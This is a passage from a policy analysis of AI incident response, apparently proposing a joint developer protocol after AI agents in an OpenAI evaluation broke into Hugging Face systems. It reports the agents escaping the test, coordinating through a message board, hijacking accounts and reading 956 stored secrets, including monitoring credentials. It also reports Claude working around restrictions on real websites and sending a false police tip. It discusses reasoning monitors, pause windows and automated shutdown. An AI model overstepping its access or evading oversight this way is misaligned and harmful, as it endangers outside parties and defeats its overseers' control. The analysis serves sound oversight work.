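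Putting the companies in touch would not have been enough. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer worried about its own data, and three more days passed before they made the connection. With a standard incident form, both companies could have listed the addresses and accounts involved, and the desk could have compared the lists even if neither company suspected the other.

The desk could also have helped Hugging Face analyze the attack. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on its own machines, which also avoided sending stolen credentials to an outside provider. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access only after the two companies had connected the incidents. Members could approve one another's security staff for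 this kind of work beforehand.

A duty desk staffed around the clock would have suited this incident because much of the activity fell on weekends. OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, and about two-thirds of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction took place on Saturday, July 11, and Sunday, July 12. But the desk could have responded only after someone reported the break-in, and the agents went from controlling one Hugging Face machine to administering several groups of machines in under 13 hours, before staff had connected the alerts.

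The attack was also fading before Hugging Face stopped it. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons it could not determine. Activity on the message board had fallen sharply by the end of the next day. Earlier isolation might therefore not have shortened the attack by much, though it would still have protected some credentials and source code.

The best opportunity to prevent the break-in was on June 27, when OpenAI could have acted alone. Suppose a week's pause in testing would have cost $1 million and prevented a $50 million break-in. Staff should then have paused if they saw more than a 2% chance of a break-in. These figures are invented, but stopping a test usually costs far less than disconnecting a customer. SANS, a security training organization, summarizes a post-mortem for security chiefs that covers giving agents named human owners and approving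 shutdown authority in advance. Somebody with that authority could have stopped the test without having to prove it was dangerous.

The restart was the other missed opportunity. OpenAI's security staff fixed the flaws they knew about but did not realize how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)). A protocol that required an outside tester to approve the restart might have revealed this, and would at least have forced someone to ask every team at OpenAI what it had seen.

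### Whom an overreaction would have hurt

If a desk had disconnected every machine and account in Hugging Face's evidence, most of the owners affected would have been innocent. The Modal application belonged to a customer whose software the agents had hijacked, and the storage account belonged to someone whose password had leaked. Isolating both would still have been justified because the agents were using them to attack others. The protocol's insurance fund should compensate such owners even though the alarm was real.

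Blocking the public websites would have been harder to justify. The agents used more than a hundred disposable addresses on one request-capturing service, which other people use for ordinary software testing. The service could have disabled these addresses individually, though the agents might have created more.

Shutting down GPT-5.6 Sol for everyone would have been the largest mistake. The agents in the attack had been running with reduced safeguards, and shutting down the public version would not have affected the research model. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production setup could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. An official or a competitor could still easily have called for a full shutdown after July 21, because GPT-5.6 Sol did take part in the attack.

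The grading scheme by Gomez and colleagues could have encouraged such an overreaction, since it gives its highest grade to any loss of control by a developer. That grade would have been reasonable here, but the right response was to stop one test and two groups of agents. A high grade should therefore speed up the response without automatically widening it.

Carriers, colocation operators and utilities would have had no useful role. Neither company has described the agents copying their models' weights, so the agents apparently still depended on OpenAI's computers. In this respect, the break-in is an easier test than the colocation case, where the developer has no control over the machines.

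### OpenAI's new emergency procedures

OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts. It is extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning to all work in which a model can use tools, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor detects a problem. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and staff then have the 30 minutes described earlier to show that the alarm is false or pause the activity. If both periods run in full, the pause comes about an hour after detection.

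The alert came at 12:03 on July 19, and by 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. A pause within an hour of the alert, for example at 12:33, might have prevented this. But staff would have had to know which activity to pause, and they only later linked the alert to ExploitGym. OpenAI is therefore building a tool that can stop evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task.

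OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to prevent the break-in. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of escape.

OpenAI wants its systems to stop the evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond. For severe cases, it eventually wants a shutdown that requires no human decision. An automatic stop makes sense for internal tests, which OpenAI can repeat, but it needs a very accurate monitor. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these experiments. If a monitor wrongly flags one agent in 1,000, a round of 20,000 agents produces about 20 false alarms. If it wrongly flags one in 100,000, there is about one false alarm every five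 rounds.

OpenAI also described this work in a letter to Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" and that OpenAI had made it harder for models to reach the internet during tests. The Next Web dates the letter September 2, but Casar (2026), replying that same day, dates it August 31.

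Casar called the letter insufficient. OpenAI had not released the agents' logs or named any government agency it had told about the incident. Casar also objected that METR's investigators could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the first message board in May and the attack on OpenAI's own machines. METR discloses these limits, and OpenAI twice widened the investigators' access at their request. A joint protocol could avoid this dispute by settling the scope of a review before an incident gives anyone a reason to hide information.

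The new procedures mostly concern what happens inside OpenAI. They cover who approves notices to affected outsiders "where appropriate", but OpenAI has not published a deadline for sending them. A joint protocol could set one. For example, it could require a developer to warn the duty desk within an hour of learning that an agent had reached the internet without permission, even if the developer did not yet know where the agent had gone.

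### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's problems in 2026 warranted a warning but not a joint shutdown. On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

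In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A joint shutdown could not have been worth its cost. Suppose that taking Claude offline for a day would cost $100 million and avert at most $1 million in harm. Even a shutdown that was certain to work would cost at least 100 times the loss it averted, so no amount of evidence would justify it. Anthropic was also able to end the problem alone by cutting its tests off from the internet.

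The access trigger would have missed the false tip, because anyone can send the police a tip without stolen credentials, and so could Claude. The protocol therefore needs a lower threshold for warnings, met when an agent has acted on an outsider's system in a way that its operator did not intend. Under Gomez and colleagues' scheme, this would usually be an "alert".

Such a warning would have to come from the developer. The police had no reason to contact a duty desk, because a false tip from Claude looks much like one from a person. A protocol could have required Anthropic to tell the website's owner within, say, 72 hours of discovering the tip. But most of the complaint was about a delay that included the time taken to discover the tip, and a reporting deadline has no effect until somebody has read the agent's records. Developers would also need to promise to review the records within a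 few days of any test with live internet access.

These warnings could be fairly common. Britain's AI Security Institute has also seen GPT-5.6 Sol act without approval on outsiders' real accounts and services, according to The Next Web. The desk should send minor cases to other developers in a weekly summary and not alert data center night staff, who could do nothing about them.

A useful warning must also include enough evidence for others to check it. In a letter about three earlier Anthropic incidents, Casar (2026) objected to the company's assurance that its production safeguards would have prevented them, because outsiders could not test this without the logs. Members could let the desk's investigators read such logs in confidence, so that other developers would know whether their own safeguards had the same gap.
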